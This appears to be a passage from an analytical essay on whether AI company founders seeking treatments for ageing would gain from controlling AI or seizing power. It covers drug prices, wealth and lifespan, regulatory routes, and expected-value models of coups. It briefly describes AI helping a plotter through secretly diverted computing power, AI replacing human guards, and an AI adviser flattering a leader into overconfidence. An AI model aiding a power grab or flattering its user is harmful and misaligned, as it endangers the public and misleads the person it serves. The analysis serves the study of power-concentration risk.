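| Gene therapies for rare diseases | $2.1 million to $4.25 million for a single treatment, 2019 to 2024 | No large fall so far | Small numbers of patients, mostly in rich countries |

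The HIV drugs became cheap, but only after a deadly delay. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, and foreign aid then paid for millions of people's treatment. AIDS still killed about two million people in 2004, eight years after effective treatment reached rich countries. Newer branded combinations still have list prices above $40,000 a year in the United States.

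In 1990, no amount of money could buy an HIV treatment that worked for long, but by 1997 anyone with good insurance could get one. A rich patient needed to survive until effective treatment arrived in 1996, and owning a drug company would have helped only if it had made that treatment arrive sooner.

Hepatitis C treatment followed the same pattern more quickly. A billionaire could buy the cure as soon as the FDA approved it, while many American states covered it for poor patients only if their livers were already badly damaged. Egypt, which had one of the world's highest infection rates, bargained for low prices, turned to local generics and treated more than four million people. Lower prices cannot help the many people elsewhere who go untreated because they don't know they are infected.

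Prices for GLP-1 drugs fell faster. In February 2026 the White House's *President Trump Launches TrumpRx.gov, Delivering Massive, Immediate Savings to Millions of Americans* (2026) announced that people paying cash could get injectable Wegovy for an average of $350 a month, and as little as $199 at some doses. TrumpRx's *Wegovy® Pill* lists the 1.5 mg tablets at $149 a month, and the 4 mg tablets at $149 until the end of August and $199 after that. The official comparison with the $1,349 list price exaggerates the fall, because insurers had long negotiated large discounts, but people without coverage do save money.

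Generic versions of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy and Ozempic, have widened access further. India's patent on the drug expired in March, and by June *No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026) described how affordable generics were changing obesity treatment there. In July, Canada approved a generic from Aspen Pharmacare for diabetes (BNN Bloomberg, *Aspen Pharmacare wins Canada approval for generic Ozempic after Novo patent expiry*, 2026).

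Low prices for generic GLP-1 drugs have not produced the expected rush of buyers in India. In *印度糖尿病全球第二多，月费降至14美元，GLP-1减肥药为何仍卖不动？*, an article for a Chinese business site, 杨 reported that sales by July had reached only about a fifth of the $261 million that the bank Nomura had forecast for 2026. The final shortfall may be smaller, because the generics had been on sale only since March and the year had five months left. Besides price, doctors and campaigners blamed the belief in some families that weight is a sign of prosperity, and the need for many women to get a husband's or parent's consent to spend money on treatment.

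Gene therapies are the strongest challenge to the idea that prices always fall. Lenmeldy, a treatment for a fatal childhood brain disease, launched in the United States in 2024 at $4.25 million. Most families could never pay that themselves, but it is about 0.04 per cent of a $10 billion fortune, the equivalent of $85 for a household with $200,000. In 2023 the FDA approved two gene therapies for sickle cell disease, priced at $2.2 million and $3.1 million. Nearly eight million people worldwide have the disease, most of them in Africa, and very few have received either therapy.

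A billionaire could afford even the most expensive of these treatments from the day it went on sale, and could buy it without any control over the company that discovered it. The comparison has limits, because governments wanted these diseases treated and the companies wanted customers. A treatment that added 50 years to life might meet more political resistance than a cure for hepatitis C.

### How many years does money buy today?

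*The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) linked 1.4 billion tax records to death records to estimate how long 40-year-olds at each income level could expect to live. Men in the richest 1 per cent could expect to reach 87.3, 14.6 years more than men in the poorest 1 per cent. Women in the richest 1 per cent could expect to reach 88.9, 10.1 years more than women in the poorest 1 per cent.

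The gains shrink rapidly near the top. A rise in household income from $14,000 to $20,000, about 40 per cent, was associated with 0.7 to 0.9 years of extra life, as was an almost ninefold rise from $224,000 to $1.95 million. The data do not report billionaires separately, but they give little reason to think that a hundredfold increase in wealth would add many more years.

Much of the gap may have little to do with buying medical care. Chetty and colleagues found that life expectancy among poor Americans was lower in areas where more people smoked, but had no significant relationship with measures of access to care. Illness can also reduce income, although the researchers tried to limit this effect by using earnings from two years earlier.

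Norway is a useful comparison because it has public healthcare for everyone. *Inntekten din sier mye om hvor lenge du kan forvente å leve* (Førde, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Jonas Minet Kinge and colleagues of more than three million Norwegians aged 40 and over. In that study, the richest 1 per cent of men outlived the poorest by 13.8 years, almost the same gap as in the United States, and the richest women outlived the poorest by 8.4 years. If paying for treatment explained most of the American gap, Norway's should be much smaller.

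Newer American figures measure wealth instead of income. Researchers followed more than 73,000 people in the United States and Europe who were aged 50 to 85 in 2010. Over the following decade, the wealthiest quarter had a death rate 40 per cent lower than the poorest quarter, according to Brown University's *Even the richest Americans face shorter lifespans than their European counterparts* (2025). If the risk of death rises by 10 per cent with each year of age, a death rate 40 per cent lower is equivalent to being about five years younger. PhillyVoice's *How rich you are determines how long you live, new report suggests* (2025) describes another analysis, which found a nine-year gap in lifespan between the richest and poorest fifths of older Americans.

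In some cases the wealthiest Americans survived only about as well as the poorest people in European countries such as Germany, France and the Netherlands. Irene Papanicolas, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the rich live longer than the poor because they can pay for care, live in safer places and have more education about health. Rich Americans still did not live longer than rich Europeans, despite those advantages.

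The well-off seem to benefit sooner when health improves. Between 2001 and 2014, life expectancy rose by 2.3 years for men in the top 5 per cent of American incomes but by only 0.3 years for men in the bottom 5 per cent. Better medicine may explain part of this difference, as may changes in smoking and diet. Whatever the cause, a billionaire has good reason to expect to be among the first to benefit from a new therapy.

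### Lawful ways around a slow regulator

Regulators can delay a treatment that a founder is willing to try. Betts-LaCroix told the May conference that his father had died of Alzheimer's disease three weeks earlier, while Retro, the company he runs, was testing its drug RTR242 in volunteers. He wished the drug had been ready but said he "could not legally dose him with it".

American law gives dangerously ill people two main ways to get unapproved drugs. Under the FDA's expanded access programme, a doctor asks for permission to use the drug, and the agency grants almost every request. The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 doesn't require the FDA's permission, but the patient must have a life-threatening condition and the drug must have completed a phase 1 trial. RTR242 had not completed one when Betts-LaCroix's father died. Under both systems the company can refuse to supply the drug, and neither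 covers a healthy 50-year-old who wants to slow ageing.

Advocates of longer life have therefore lobbied for broader laws. In 2023 Montana extended its own right-to-try law to people who are not terminally ill, and in 2025 it created a licence for clinics that sell experimental treatments. The drugs must still have completed a first-stage trial, which gives little evidence of whether they work. Clinics must also spend 2 per cent of their yearly profits on helping Montana residents get treatment.

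Founders can also travel for treatment. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own. Johnson went there for Minicircle's experimental gene therapy, which is meant to raise levels of a protein that helps muscles grow. The reported price was about $25,000, which many people who are not billionaires could afford. No large trial has shown that the treatment lengthens life.

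Some longevity funders have financial ties to Próspera. Peter Thiel has invested in Pronomos Capital, a venture fund that backs the zone, and Brian Armstrong's company Coinbase invested in it in 2025. This does not show that either man wants medical treatment there, since the zone also offers low taxes and light regulation to many other kinds of business. The zone may not last, because Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022 and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. But a rich patient needs only one country to allow a treatment, and can look elsewhere if that country stops allowing it.

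Off-label prescribing is a simpler route. Doctors in many countries may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the regulator has not assessed, which is how healthy people get metformin or rapamycin in the hope of living longer. None of this requires political power beyond ordinary lobbying.

People disagree about how much of an obstacle regulation is. When the chair of the May panel asked how ready the system was for breakthroughs in longevity, Betts-LaCroix gave it ten out of ten and said only the breakthroughs were missing. John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association, gave it four, partly because doctors get little training in prevention and little money for it. Whyte's complaint matters most to ordinary patients, since a founder can hire a doctor who specialises in prevention.

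### A founder's access and everyone else's

Markets can give a founder life-extending therapies without reaching most people. In the cost-sharing example, 100 million paying patients would bring the research cost down to $1,000 each and provide plenty of evidence about side effects, but they would be little more than 1 per cent of the world's population. A founder who cared only about their own life would not need the rest of the world to get the treatment.

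Companies have less reason to study diseases whose sufferers cannot pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that this is why there is too little research on malaria. Companies are less likely to neglect ageing, because rich people grow old too. But they might still design treatments that only a modern hospital can deliver, or concentrate on the conditions that wealthy patients worry about most.

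Patents can keep a drug expensive for years after it becomes cheap to make. *The GLP-1 Patent Split* (Jomard, 2026) contrasts India, where generic semaglutide sells for a fraction of the branded price, with markets where patents still protect the original. *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them* (Verma, 2026) argues that drug companies will make access difficult for poorer countries even as prices fall, although those countries bear more of the burden of metabolic disease.

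Public programmes also leave gaps in access, which would not affect a billionaire who could pay full price. A new Medicare scheme offers GLP-1 drugs for as little as $50 a month, but *The Medicare GLP-1 Discount Has One Big Catch* (Fortiér, 2026) reports that some patients cannot get the discount because they have certain conditions that the drugs are approved to treat.

Delay would be especially harmful with a treatment for ageing, because a drug that only slows ageing does much less for people who start it late. HIV drugs took about 20 years to reach half of the people who needed them. If a treatment for ageing spread at the same speed, many people would be too old to gain much from it by the time they could get it.

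## What could control of AI give that money could not?

A founder who can afford any therapy on the market gains from controlling AI only if control brings something that a customer can't buy. There are six main candidates, but for most of them, a rich customer could get nearly the same benefit, or running a company would be enough.

### Pointing computing power at ageing

Computing power is scarce, and whoever runs an AI company has a large say in how the company uses its share. In September 2025 Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth. If there is too little for both, he wrote, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize" (quoted in The Decoder). A founder who wanted to live longer could prioritize research on ageing before anyone else did.

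Altman was arguing for more data centres, not for rationing. In the same post, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) also quotes, he proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, the project that came second would wait only ten weeks for its own 10 gigawatts. The factory was a vision, and real shortages may last much longer, but they would only delay the research.

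So far, AI companies have aimed their biology work more at disease than at ageing. In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-person startup, for roughly $400 million in stock, according to R&D World. By September it had built a wet lab for physical experiments, Reuters reported in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists partnerships with six organisations and describes the company's own drug programmes, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

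Other developers have put money into data. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta are together investing $300 million in the open-data project led by Biohub. That sum is about a third of one per cent of Alphabet's capital spending in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is supporting more than $125 million in grants for public scientific datasets, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). The foundation also has a programme on Alzheimer's disease.

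The companies' announcements do not give the share of their computing power that goes to biology, let alone ageing. But none of these programmes is meant to slow ageing, and a leader who mainly wanted to live to 150 would be unlikely to prioritise childhood muscular dystrophy. OpenAI's work with Retro is still the closest any of the companies has come to trying to slow ageing.

The computing can also be cheap by a billionaire's standards. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's models designed binders, small proteins that latch on to a target protein, as many drugs do. Outside laboratories confirmed successful binders for 14 of the 15 targets. The company allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). Most protein designers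 could not spend that much.

The $10,000 covered running specialised biology software, but not the use of Claude or the laboratory tests. Anthropic has since made more than 30 biology models about four times faster on average and released the code publicly, so the same work might now cost about $2,500.

More computing power would not shorten the clinical trials. Anthropic acknowledges that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

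Drug companies already use AI to work on the diseases they choose without owning an AI developer. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that OpenAI has agreements with Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi, and that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to provide Claude to over 30,000 Bristol Myers Squibb employees. According to MedCity News (2026), Bristol Myers Squibb now screens all its small-molecule drug candidates with AI before they reach a laboratory, and aims to cut development times by 30 per cent.

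AI companies want more life-science business. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said the company wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The chief executive of an AI company can start a project that no customer has asked for and protect it when computing power runs short, which could matter to a founder who wants results soon. But this requires only leading a company, which is the mildest kind of control, and a founder with a large enough contract could get most of the same benefit.

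### Using models that outsiders cannot

A contract would be less useful if AI companies stopped selling access to their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. People in both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

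Insiders can already do things with these models that customers can't, because they can use versions that haven't been released.

AI companies have a particular reason to restrict the use of their models for biology, because a model that can help design a drug might also help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 Anthropic was blocking life-science research in its most capable model, though it planned an access programme for scientists. Until that programme opened, paying for the model did not let a biologist use it to study ageing.

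In the protein experiment, such a biologist would have lost little by using a weaker model. When each model worked on all its targets in one session, 26.7 per cent of the designs from Mythos Preview bound to their targets, compared with 22.6 per cent of those from the less capable Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on TNFα, the protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, while Mythos Preview failed. The gap could be much wider in more open-ended research, or if companies withheld several generations of models.

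A company can keep a model private and sell a drug that the model helped to find. Anthropic used an internal research model to speed up 30 biology models, then gave the code away. It has less reason to give away a medicine than code, because it has plenty of reason to sell the medicine. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes curing diseases as the company's plan for growth and profit. Mills notes that companies could keep their most capable AI in-house and still offer outsiders products for science.

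Insiders might still benefit sooner, because they would hear about a discovery first and the most reckless might try it before anyone had tested it. But the leading developers are only a few months apart, and at the death rates used earlier, a healthy 60-year-old has about a 0.4 per cent chance of dying in any six months.

A head start would matter much more to someone who was already dying. A founder with a rare cancer might want the best private model to design a personal treatment, and getting it a few months earlier could save their life. They would need the company's cooperation, but a large investor or a patient in a research study might also get that without controlling the company.

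### Being shut out

The most serious reason for a founder to want control of AI is the fear of being shut out of life-extension therapy. Money can buy a therapy only if somebody develops it and agrees to sell it. If a government or a rival prevents either, even the largest fortune may not help.

Billionaires could travel to avoid one country's ban on a treatment. But if AI were the only quick way to find that treatment, a worldwide ban on advanced AI could leave them with nothing to buy. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development that was meant to be brief might become a permanent ban.

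He describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the people who decide when to launch superintelligence are never very old or very sick. It would suit them to wait for decades. By the launch date, a new group would have replaced them and would have its own reasons to wait.

Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay in AI development. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. He thinks a strictly enforced global agreement to delay it would be especially likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

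A government might also take over the leading AI project and ration the therapy by medical need, age or lottery. An 82-year-old billionaire could then have to wait behind millions of younger people.

A hostile rival might be worse still. In an online debate about whether money will matter after AGI, some people argued that whoever controls the AI might not respect existing fortunes. In that case, good terms with the project's leaders could matter more than savings. A founder who believed this would have a reason to become one of those leaders.

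A government ban on a proven treatment for ageing would be hard to sustain, because it would deny the treatment to politicians, voters and their parents. A ban on the AI needed to discover the treatment would be easier to sustain, because nobody could identify the particular people the AI would have saved.

The same fear is also a reason to want guarantees of access. A reliable guarantee would satisfy a founder who worries only about being left out. A law that paused AI development could set the conditions for ending the pause and exempt specialised medical AI. A government that took over an AI project could commit in advance to license any therapy to several manufacturers. Open data and code also help, because nobody can easily take back files that thousands of laboratories have copied.

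Suppose five leaders each fear that one of the others will shut them out. If they compete for control with equal chances and the winner excludes the rest, each has a 20 per cent chance of getting anything. A guarantee against being shut out would give them all better odds even if it were only 30 per cent likely to hold, before counting the dangers of the contest. All five could also support the same guarantee, whereas each attempt to win control would give the other four more to fear.

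A leader who was well ahead of the others, or who did not trust any government to keep its word, might judge differently. Such distrust would sometimes be reasonable, since governments can repeal laws, as Honduras repealed the law that allowed Próspera. How much this motive matters therefore depends on how far leaders trust other people's promises, and institutions can strengthen that trust.

### Staying alive afterwards

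Accidents and violence would become the main threats to life if medicine cured ageing. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for average remaining life would double to 2,800 if the death rate behind it were halved.

A billionaire can buy bodyguards and a safer car, but not protection from a world war or an engineered pandemic. Someone who controlled very powerful AI might be able to prevent those. If that added 1,400 years to their life, it would be worth as much as the cure for ageing.

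This reasoning treats a year of life in the distant future as being worth as much as next year. If a person discounts future years at a rate *ρ*, and faces a constant mortality hazard *m*, the discounted length of their remaining life is

1 / (*m* + *ρ*)

At a 3 per cent discount rate, someone who has 40 years left today has a discounted life of 1 / (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years. The table compares this with their discounted life after a cure for ageing, and after the remaining risks are also halved.

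| Discount rate | Today | Ageing cured | Remaining risks also halved | Gain from the halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 1,400 years | 2,800 years | 1,400 years |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 583 years | 737 years | 154 years |
| 1.5% | 25 years | 63.6 years | 65.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 3% | 18 years | 32.6 years | 32.9 years | Less than 5 months |

At an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, curing ageing adds more than 14 discounted years to a life. Halving the remaining risks of death adds less than five months, because the extra centuries are so far away that discounting removes almost all their value. Even a person who could never die would have a discounted life of only 33.3 years.

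Discounting therefore weakens the safety motive much more than it weakens the fear of being shut out. Without discounting, losing access to the cure would mean losing 1,360 years, about the same as the gain from extra safety. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the loss from being shut out would be almost 40 times the gain from extra safety.

The 3 per cent discount rate may be too high for founders who pay for research in the hope of living for centuries, since they may care about the distant future more than most people do. At 0.1 per cent, the extra safety is still worth 154 years. Nobody has measured the rates that founders use.

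Founders would not need to control AI to reduce their risk of dying in a war or pandemic. Preventing these disasters protects everyone, so a founder can work on it alongside governments and millions of other people. Seizing power would also bring new risks to the founder's life.

### Living on more energy and computing power

An ordinary human life, even one of 1,400 years, would not need an ever larger share of the world's resources, though some people argue that a very long life would. The average American now uses roughly 10 kilowatts of power, counting all kinds of energy. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, using that much for 1,400 years would cost about $12 million, a small fraction of a $10 billion fortune.

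They would gain little by saving for much longer, because something else would probably kill them first. At the death rate behind the 1,400-year figure, fewer than one person in a thousand would survive 10,000 years.

The argument is more persuasive for a mind that runs on a computer. Such a mind could keep backup copies, which would protect it from most accidents. More computing power could let it think faster and fit more experience into each year. If the amount of experience is what matters, a mind with twice the resources could have twice as much life, with no obvious limit.

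One view in the same online debate about money after AGI was that personal wants are soon satisfied. If AI made everyone enormously rich, people might be able to buy a planet for what a house costs today, but owning a whole planet would make someone's life little better than owning half of one.

Others replied that people would want to turn a planet into computing power for their own minds, not use it as a holiday home, and that planets would not stay cheap if many people wanted to do this. People who upgraded their minds might also outcompete those who didn't, so even someone with modest wants could feel forced to upgrade.

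A defender of the first view granted part of this. If someone values life almost in proportion to its length, even at enormous scales, and how long they live depends on money, then a planet could be worth nearly twice as much to them as half a planet. The second condition might not hold, because a government could guarantee everyone enough computing power to go on living.

This motive would be more dangerous than the wish for a therapy, because energy used to run one person's mind is not available to run another's, while people can share medical knowledge without using it up. A founder who wanted as much energy as possible would gain by taking other people's share and would not be satisfied with a guaranteed comfortable minimum.

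However, the argument depends on running a human mind on a computer, which nobody has done, and people disagree about whether the result would be the same person or only a copy. It also requires a founder to have unusual wishes, far more ambitious than those Altman has described. And as long as property rights held, a founder could seek a larger share of resources by investing, without controlling AI. For now, the argument shows that a person could have an unlimited appetite for life, but not that any particular founder does.

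### Keeping it from others

Christopher Wareham, a bioethicist who studies ageing, has warned that the longer rich people live, the more their wealth compounds, and that greater wealth brings more political influence. If a fortune grew by 5 per cent a year while the economy grew by 3 per cent, the fortune would roughly double relative to the economy in 40 years and be 47 times as large relative to it after 200.

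Few fortunes grow like this for long, because owners spend money, pay taxes and make bad investments, and heirs divide what is left. A very long life would prevent only the division among heirs. Families and foundations can already hold wealth for centuries, so the concern is partly about how societies tax and limit wealth.

Influence can also accumulate without money. A person who stayed in charge for 200 years could outlast every rival and appoint generations of officials. Musk raised a similar worry, that leadership might never change if leaders never died.

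These advantages would be greatest if most other people still died at the usual age. If everyone lived longer, rivals would have time to build up wealth and experience too. Someone who wanted to dominate others might therefore want to keep the therapy scarce.

Control of the therapy would itself be a source of power. If patients needed a new dose every year, whoever supplied it could reward supporters with treatment and threaten to let opponents age.

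None of this makes the founder's own life longer, and withholding the treatment would deprive them of the safety evidence and research funding that a large market brings. The founder gains rank or power over other people, and a long life is the means of getting it.

A sick founder who pushed for one of the first hundred doses would have a different motive, and would not object if the company made a million doses the following year.

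The two motives would lead to different choices if a founder could have the same long life only on the condition that everyone else had it too. A founder who only wanted to live longer would accept at once. One who refused would want something other than a longer life, and would probably look for another way to get it if nobody ever cured ageing.

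## Does the prospect of a much longer life make a power grab more or less attractive?

A founder who fears missing out on a treatment for ageing might consider seizing power to be sure of getting it. But a failed attempt could end in prison or death, and someone who hopes to live for centuries has far more to lose than someone with 40 years left. Whether the prospect of a longer life makes a power grab more attractive depends mostly on how likely the founder is to get the treatment without one.

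### How likely would success have to be?

Let *S* be the number of years a leader can expect to live without attempting a power grab, *C* the number after a successful attempt, and *F* the number after a failed one. If *p* is the chance of success, trying gives the leader an average of *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F* years. That is more than *S* only if

*p* > (*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

Suppose a successful power grab would give the leader 1,500 more years of life. That is slightly more than the 1,400 Bostrom assumes after a cure for ageing, because control of powerful AI might also protect them from wars and pandemics. A failed attempt would leave them 20 years on average, since they might die at once or spend the rest of an ordinary life in prison.

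If companies are going to sell the therapy, the leader can expect 1,400 years without doing anything illegal. A power grab would then be worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded 1,380/1,480, or 93 per cent, and few plotters could honestly be that confident. But if the leader thinks ordinary access is equally likely to bring 1,400 years or 40, *S* falls to 720, and a 47 per cent chance of success is enough.

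| Chance of getting the therapy by ordinary means | Expected years without a power grab | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | 93% |
| 75% | 1,060 | 70% |
| 50% | 720 | 47% |
| 25% | 380 | 24% |
| None | 40 | 1.4% |

The leader's wish for a long life is the same in every row, so the fear of exclusion makes the gamble attractive. A stronger wish or a better therapy would not have the same effect. If the therapy gave people 14,000 years and a successful ruler 15,000, the leader would still need a 93 per cent chance of success to justify the gamble.

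Doubts about the science don't make a power grab more attractive either. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody can treat ageing, whoever is in charge. The leader can then expect 720 years without a power grab, as in the coin-flip case, but only 770 after a successful one, so the chance of success must again exceed 93 per cent. By this calculation, seizing power makes sense only to someone who thinks that the therapy will exist and that other people will keep it from them.

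Valuing distant years less makes the gamble less attractive in both main cases. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the chance of success needed to justify it rises from 93 to more than 99 per cent if the therapy will be on sale, and from 47 to 64 per cent if there is an even chance of access.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only the leader's own years of life. Most people would refuse to stage a coup however good the odds, because they think it is wrong or because of what it would do to their families and everyone else. A leader may also have reasons to seize power that are unrelated to living longer, such as an ideology or a belief that nobody else can be trusted with AI. Those reasons could lead them to try even when their chance of success is too low for a longer life alone to justify the attempt.

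Leaders can also overestimate their chance of seizing power. Someone who put that chance at 95 per cent would expect to gain 26 years by trying, even with the therapy on sale. If the true chance were 50 per cent, they would lose 640 years on average. Founders may be especially prone to this mistake, because those who became very rich have usually won at least one bet that other people thought unwise. An AI adviser that flattered its user would make the overconfidence worse.

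AI could also improve a plotter's actual chances of success by providing far more help than any past plotter has had. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of an AI company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million very capable people working out how to seize power.

Finally, a frightened leader could press for a guarantee of access instead of seizing power. A guarantee that raised their chance of getting the therapy from 50 to 75 per cent would add 340 years to their expected life without the danger of a power grab.

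### Does having plenty make coups less tempting?

In an online discussion of how AI might concentrate power, one commenter argued that coups become less appealing as people come closer to satisfying their selfish wants. In a poor country, seizing the state may be the only way to get rich. If AI made everyone at least fairly rich, a plotter would risk a comfortable life for luxuries that would add little to it.

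The commenter gave the example of Norway, which earned a great deal from oil without becoming much more authoritarian. They expected Norway to remain a democracy and share the money fairly widely even if income from natural resources grew to 95 per cent of its economy. Another participant thought Congo and Nigeria were more typical of countries with valuable resources. The commenter replied that neither had been a rich democracy beforehand, but conceded that this left Norway as the only example.

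Norway is a weak guide to a world with advanced AI. Norwegians do most of the country's work and staff its army, so a government that tried to keep all the oil money would face strikes and perhaps mutiny. AI could take away much of their bargaining power.

The most important reply in the discussion was that factions may fight because they fear for their survival. If whoever controlled AI could crush opponents without worrying about a revolt, each faction would have reason to strike first, however rich its members were, because people who expect a rival to kill them have almost nothing to lose by trying to seize power.

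A treatment for ageing could make a power grab less attractive to founders who are sure of getting it, because it would satisfy another of their important wants and give them centuries of life to lose in a failed coup. Founders who expect to be left out could find a power grab more attractive, since they urgently want something that money can't buy them.

Some wants may also have no limit. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, pointed out that an autocrat's spending goes beyond the food, shelter and clothing one person can use. Palaces such as Versailles were expensive, but he thought most of the cost of autocrats came from their appetites for military power, prestige and territory. A founder with appetites like these would still have them after getting the therapy, and would have much longer to pursue them.

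### Rulers and longer lives

In September 2025 a microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about living longer as they walked with Kim Jong Un to a military parade in Beijing. Xi said people might soon live to 150, and Putin said through an interpreter that organ transplants could bring "immortality" (Troianovski and Buckley, *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*). China's state broadcaster was carrying the scene live to other media, including Reuters and the Associated Press (Global News, 2025).

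The microphone caught only fragments, and accounts differ on who said what. Krotoski's *To them, ageing is a technical problem* (2025) attributes the remark about living to 150 to Putin. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) noted that replacing one liver after another is unlikely to help, because ageing affects the whole body.

This was small talk, and in the reported fragments neither man said he wanted a longer life in order to stay in power. But a longer life could give a ruler more time in power. Krotoski points out that death limits the rule of even a leader who has all the power, influence and money they could want. Both men had already overseen constitutional changes that let them stay in office longer. A founder, by contrast, doesn't need to hold office to enjoy a long life.

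Ending ageing might not keep most dictators in power for much longer. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg describes a statistical model based on records of past political leaders. He estimated how much a ruler's age affects the risk of losing power, then removed that effect. Authoritarian leaders typically lasted about 12 years, and without ageing they would last about four years more. He said few dictators die at home in bed because most lose power to rivals in their own circle.

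The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried, and has estimated an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia today if he had been able to live forever. In *What the Future Holds*, published on Bet On It, Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China changed course after Mao. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps totalitarian regimes solve the problem of succession. Life extension could do this, because a ruler who never aged would rarely need a successor.

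Sandberg and Caplan could both be right, because an average can hide a few extreme cases. A commenter on *Forever Leaders*, an online essay about ageless dictators, made this point by comparing Stalin with Bachir Gemayel, who was assassinated within weeks of being elected president of Lebanon. A cure for ageing wouldn't have helped Gemayel, but it might have helped Stalin a great deal. If 49 out of 50 dictators each ruled for 12 years and the other ruled for 1,000, that one ruler would account for 63 per cent of their combined years in power. Past records can't show how likely such a ruler is, because every past ruler aged and none had advanced AI to watch for plots.

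Aubrey de Grey, the longevity campaigner, has given three reasons not to worry about immortal tyrants, according to The New Atlantis. People could still assassinate them, the spread of democracy would stop them from taking power, and one lasting tyrant might be better than a series of increasingly bad ones. The magazine objects that tyrants already guard themselves carefully. AI could protect them even better by replacing human guards who might change sides. The Soviet and Chinese examples also count against de Grey's last point, since the ruler's death brought some relief in both countries.

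### What happens to people who give up power

Rulers often cling to office because losing it is dangerous. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) covers 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003, and records what happened to them in the year after they left. Of those who left by the normal rules, for instance after losing an election, 92 per cent retired safely. Of those whom opponents removed by irregular means, such as a coup, 20 per cent escaped punishment, while 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent were killed.

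Goemans argues that rulers who expect a coup may gamble on war, because failure could hardly leave them worse off. His examples include Idi Amin of Uganda, who went to war with Tanzania in 1978 after part of his own army revolted. Leaders who started international conflicts were less likely to be removed by force, but this does not prove that they started them because they feared a coup.

The same reasoning applies to a power grab. If a leader would do as badly after stepping down as after a failed attempt, *S* equals *F*, and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile in years of life. A safe way to step down removes this pressure. Exile once gave many rulers that option, as Krcmaric (2018) describes in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went into exile in Hawaii, and Amin lived in a villa in Saudi Arabia.

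Offering the same comfort to people who have tried and failed to seize power would be a mistake. In the coin-flip case, if a failed plotter could expect 400 years of life instead of 20, the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile would fall from 47 to 29 per cent.

Technology founders can lose power much more safely than most autocrats. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that 23 per cent of the African rulers who had lost power since the end of the Cold War went into exile, about 8 per cent went to jail, and 5 per cent died violently. By contrast, Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million from speeches in the United States between 2007 and 2015. A departing founder can expect something closer to the Clintons' experience. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, now invests in NewLimit, and Altman kept his freedom and his investments when OpenAI's board dismissed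 him in 2023.

A founder who seized a country would give up this safety and take on the risks that rulers face. Suppose they governed for 16 years, Sandberg's average for dictators who do not age, and opponents then overthrew them. With an 18 per cent chance of dying at that point, and 1,400 more years if they survived, they would live about 1,160 years on average after taking power. They would have done better to stay a rich customer, even though their power grab succeeded.

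The figure of 1,500 years for a successful ruler therefore assumes that AI would make ruling far safer than it has ever been. That is possible if AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could turn against the ruler, but the founder would have to trust the AI to stay loyal for centuries.

Founders could also become unable to step down safely, even if they never attempt a coup. A founder who expected a hostile government to jail them or confiscate their fortune as soon as they left their company would be in much the same position as a ruler who fears a coup.

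### Would a ruler with centuries ahead treat people better?

For a founder deciding whether to seize power, it matters whether a rival who won would share the life-extension therapy. The founder could lose more than a thousand years of life if the rival withheld it, but would lose few if the rival shared it.

Olson gives some reason to expect rulers with a long future to treat people better. He compared governments to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a "stationary bandit" who settles in one place does better by taxing people lightly enough that they keep working. A ruler who expects to lose power soon has the roving bandit's incentive to take everything now.

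For example, suppose a factory is worth $100 million and pays $5 million a year in tax. A ruler who expected to last 12 years would collect only $60 million in tax, and so would gain more by seizing the factory. Leaving it alone would bring in more only if the ruler expected to stay for more than 20 years. This is why Olson thought a king's subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king".

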